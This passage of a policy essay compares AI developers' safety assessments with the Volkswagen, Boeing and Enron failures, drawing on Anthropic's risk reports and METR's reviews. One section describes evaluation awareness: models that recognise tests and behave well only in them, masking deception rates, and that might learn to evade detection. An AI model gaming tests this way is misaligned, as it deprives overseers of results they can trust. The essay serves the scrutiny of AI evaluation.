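| Test results will not carry over to use | Models misbehave much more often in ordinary work than in developers' tests of similar tasks | The rates match for several models, including in tests that the models cannot tell from ordinary work |
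| Reports will remain in use after the system changes | A developer relies on an old assessment to justify using a stronger model that it did not cover | Developers routinely complete a new assessment before they use a stronger model internally |
| Developers will choose definitions that suit them | A developer redefines a threshold as it approaches it, or publishes only the most convenient of several reasonable figures | Developers fix their definitions in advance and announce results that hurt them |
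| Evaluators who depend on access will hold back | Developers exclude critics or block their findings, or evaluators soften conclusions to keep access | Critics keep their access for years, and evaluators with a legal right of access reach similar conclusions |
| Developers will give false technical explanations that outsiders cannot check | Internal records later contradict an explanation whose evidence the developer had withheld | Investigators whom the developer did not choose see the full evidence and repeatedly confirm the explanations |

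### A model can recognise a test without anyone intending it

Volkswagen's engineers had to store the official test cycles in the car's software. An AI model may learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Tests often look artificial, and developers train models partly by rewarding good results. A model that can tell a test from real work might therefore learn to behave well mainly in tests, even if nobody at the company intended or noticed it.

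Suppose a model deceives its users in 4% of ordinary tasks. It recognises three-quarters of the developer's tests and never deceives users in those, but still does so in 4% of the rest. The developer will measure a rate of 1% and can certify that figure in good faith, although the rate in ordinary use is four times as high. An outside evaluator who repeats the tests will also get 1%, just as the EPA could reproduce Volkswagen's laboratory results.

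METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" but did not give a rate, so nobody can correct a test result for this awareness. Even a count of how often a model mentions being in a test would give only a minimum, because the model might recognise other tests without mentioning it.

A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way outside it. A developer could check this by running the same tasks in more and less realistic settings and seeing whether the model behaves worse when the setting looks real. A clean result on ordinary tests is not enough. METR warned that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because the models might have learned to evade detection.

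This possibility also affects how regulators should define cheating on a test. A rule based on effects, like the American definition of a defeat device, would cover a model that had accidentally learned to recognise tests, while a rule based on purpose, like the English High Court's definition, would not. An effects-based rule would also let a regulator require a correction without accusing anyone of fraud.

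Once a developer knows that its model often recognises tests, it should say so beside the result, and leaving this out is no longer an honest error.

### Reports that lag behind the newest model

Boeing did not update its preliminary safety assessment of MCAS after expanding the system. AI developers can easily end up with outdated assessments too, because they replace their models so often. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit misleading "within days or weeks". They propose that findings should expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

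Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows how quickly a report can become outdated. Its section on automated research covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May, pointed out that the section did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. The outside review of Anthropic's argument therefore did not cover the newer model either.

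That did not make the report false, because its claims had a definite scope. But it would have become misleading if Anthropic had used it to reassure people about Mythos Preview. The three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October also show why a summary every three months is too slow. A developer could start using a new model for research soon after sending one summary and not describe the risks until the next.

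### Choosing what to count

When no standard measure exists, a company can pick one that makes it look good. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The company did not address the legal and ethical problems with its data.

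Anthropic's index of AI-led research involves more defensible choices, but they still affect the result. The index rates research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without any human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

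Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff performed the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). By these ratings, Claude led 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the research was rated AL3 or above, and none was rated AL5.

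The headline figure of 26% depends on where raters draw the line between "close direction" and "supervision". At least 64% of the work is at AL3 (90% minus 26%). If a more generous rater moved a quarter of that work up one level, the headline figure would rise to about 42%. A stricter rater could lower it just as easily, and both could be rating honestly.

A rating from a separate Claude model is not independent, since both models might misunderstand the work in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. This risk does not mean that Claude favours Anthropic, or even that a higher figure would favour the company. Outsiders could check the ratings with fairly little effort by reviewing the records for a random sample of a few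 hundred tasks. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor key metrics, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, but it has not yet shown how well their ratings agree with Claude's.

Asking employees is no substitute for measuring how much AI speeds up their work. A 2025 trial by METR measured how AI tools affected 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks. The programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster, but the tasks had taken 19% longer, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it shows that honest, experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up or slowing them down.

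Other measures of Anthropic's research give very different impressions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the company's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He estimated that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, if code quality had stayed about the same. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

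| What the measure counts | Result for Anthropic in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research that Claude leads | 26% | Claude assigned the ratings |
| Code merged per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 level | More code is not the same as more research |
| Researcher output, inferred from code | More than 2 times | Assumes the code is of similar quality |
| Employees' own estimates of productivity | About 12 times | Informal polls, which METR called very weak evidence |
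| Rate of improvement on benchmarks | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Favours tasks that are easy to check |

A company could report "12 times" to investors and "1.9 times" to regulators without inventing either number. Anthropic has itself published several of these measures, including some inconvenient ones.

The "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, offers a clearer test. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it, judging by METR's November study and the text of the policy. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The prediction about convenient definitions would gain support if Anthropic avoided the threshold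 by giving "dramatic" a narrow meaning it had not stated before, and lose support if Anthropic accepted that it had crossed the threshold and followed its rules.

### Evaluators who need an invitation

Unlike Andersen, which depended on fees from Enron, METR takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies give it access to models and credits to run them. But an evaluator that needs access to private models can do little if developers stop providing it.

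OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said their review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that it had an informal understanding that the reviewers would check only for confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", and had attached a similar note to its evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

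So far, METR's experience at Anthropic counts against the prediction that evaluators will hold back. In May 2026 METR published a review finding that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other faults, METR criticised a staff survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic still let METR spend about 11 weeks examining internal data from August. METR then reported that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL.

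That is a better outcome than at Enron, where the client got its critic at Andersen removed. But one well-known evaluator's experience doesn't show how others would be treated. Anthropic would have attracted attention by excluding METR after a critical review, while a less prominent group might lose access without anyone noticing. We also hear mainly from evaluators whom developers admitted, since those they turned away have no private evidence to publish.

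### Explanations with the evidence removed

METR concluded in November that AI was responsible for most of the speed-up in Anthropic's progress, about 80% by an estimate it called very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic had the right to remove private information from the report, and METR said Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions. According to Infobae, METR thinks the public must therefore trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

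McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His explanation is plausible, but a developer with something to hide could give the same one, and readers cannot tell from the redactions which is the case.

Still, Anthropic's case differs from Volkswagen's 2014 explanations because an outside group, METR, saw the evidence before the company removed it. METR compared the public risk report with the private version and found that the public one gave too low an impression of the risk. The comparison does not show whether Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. METR was also unsure how to interpret some of the evidence, so a second group might read it differently. To test this, California could appoint another evaluator to examine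 the unredacted material and report whether it agrees with METR, without publishing the company's secrets.
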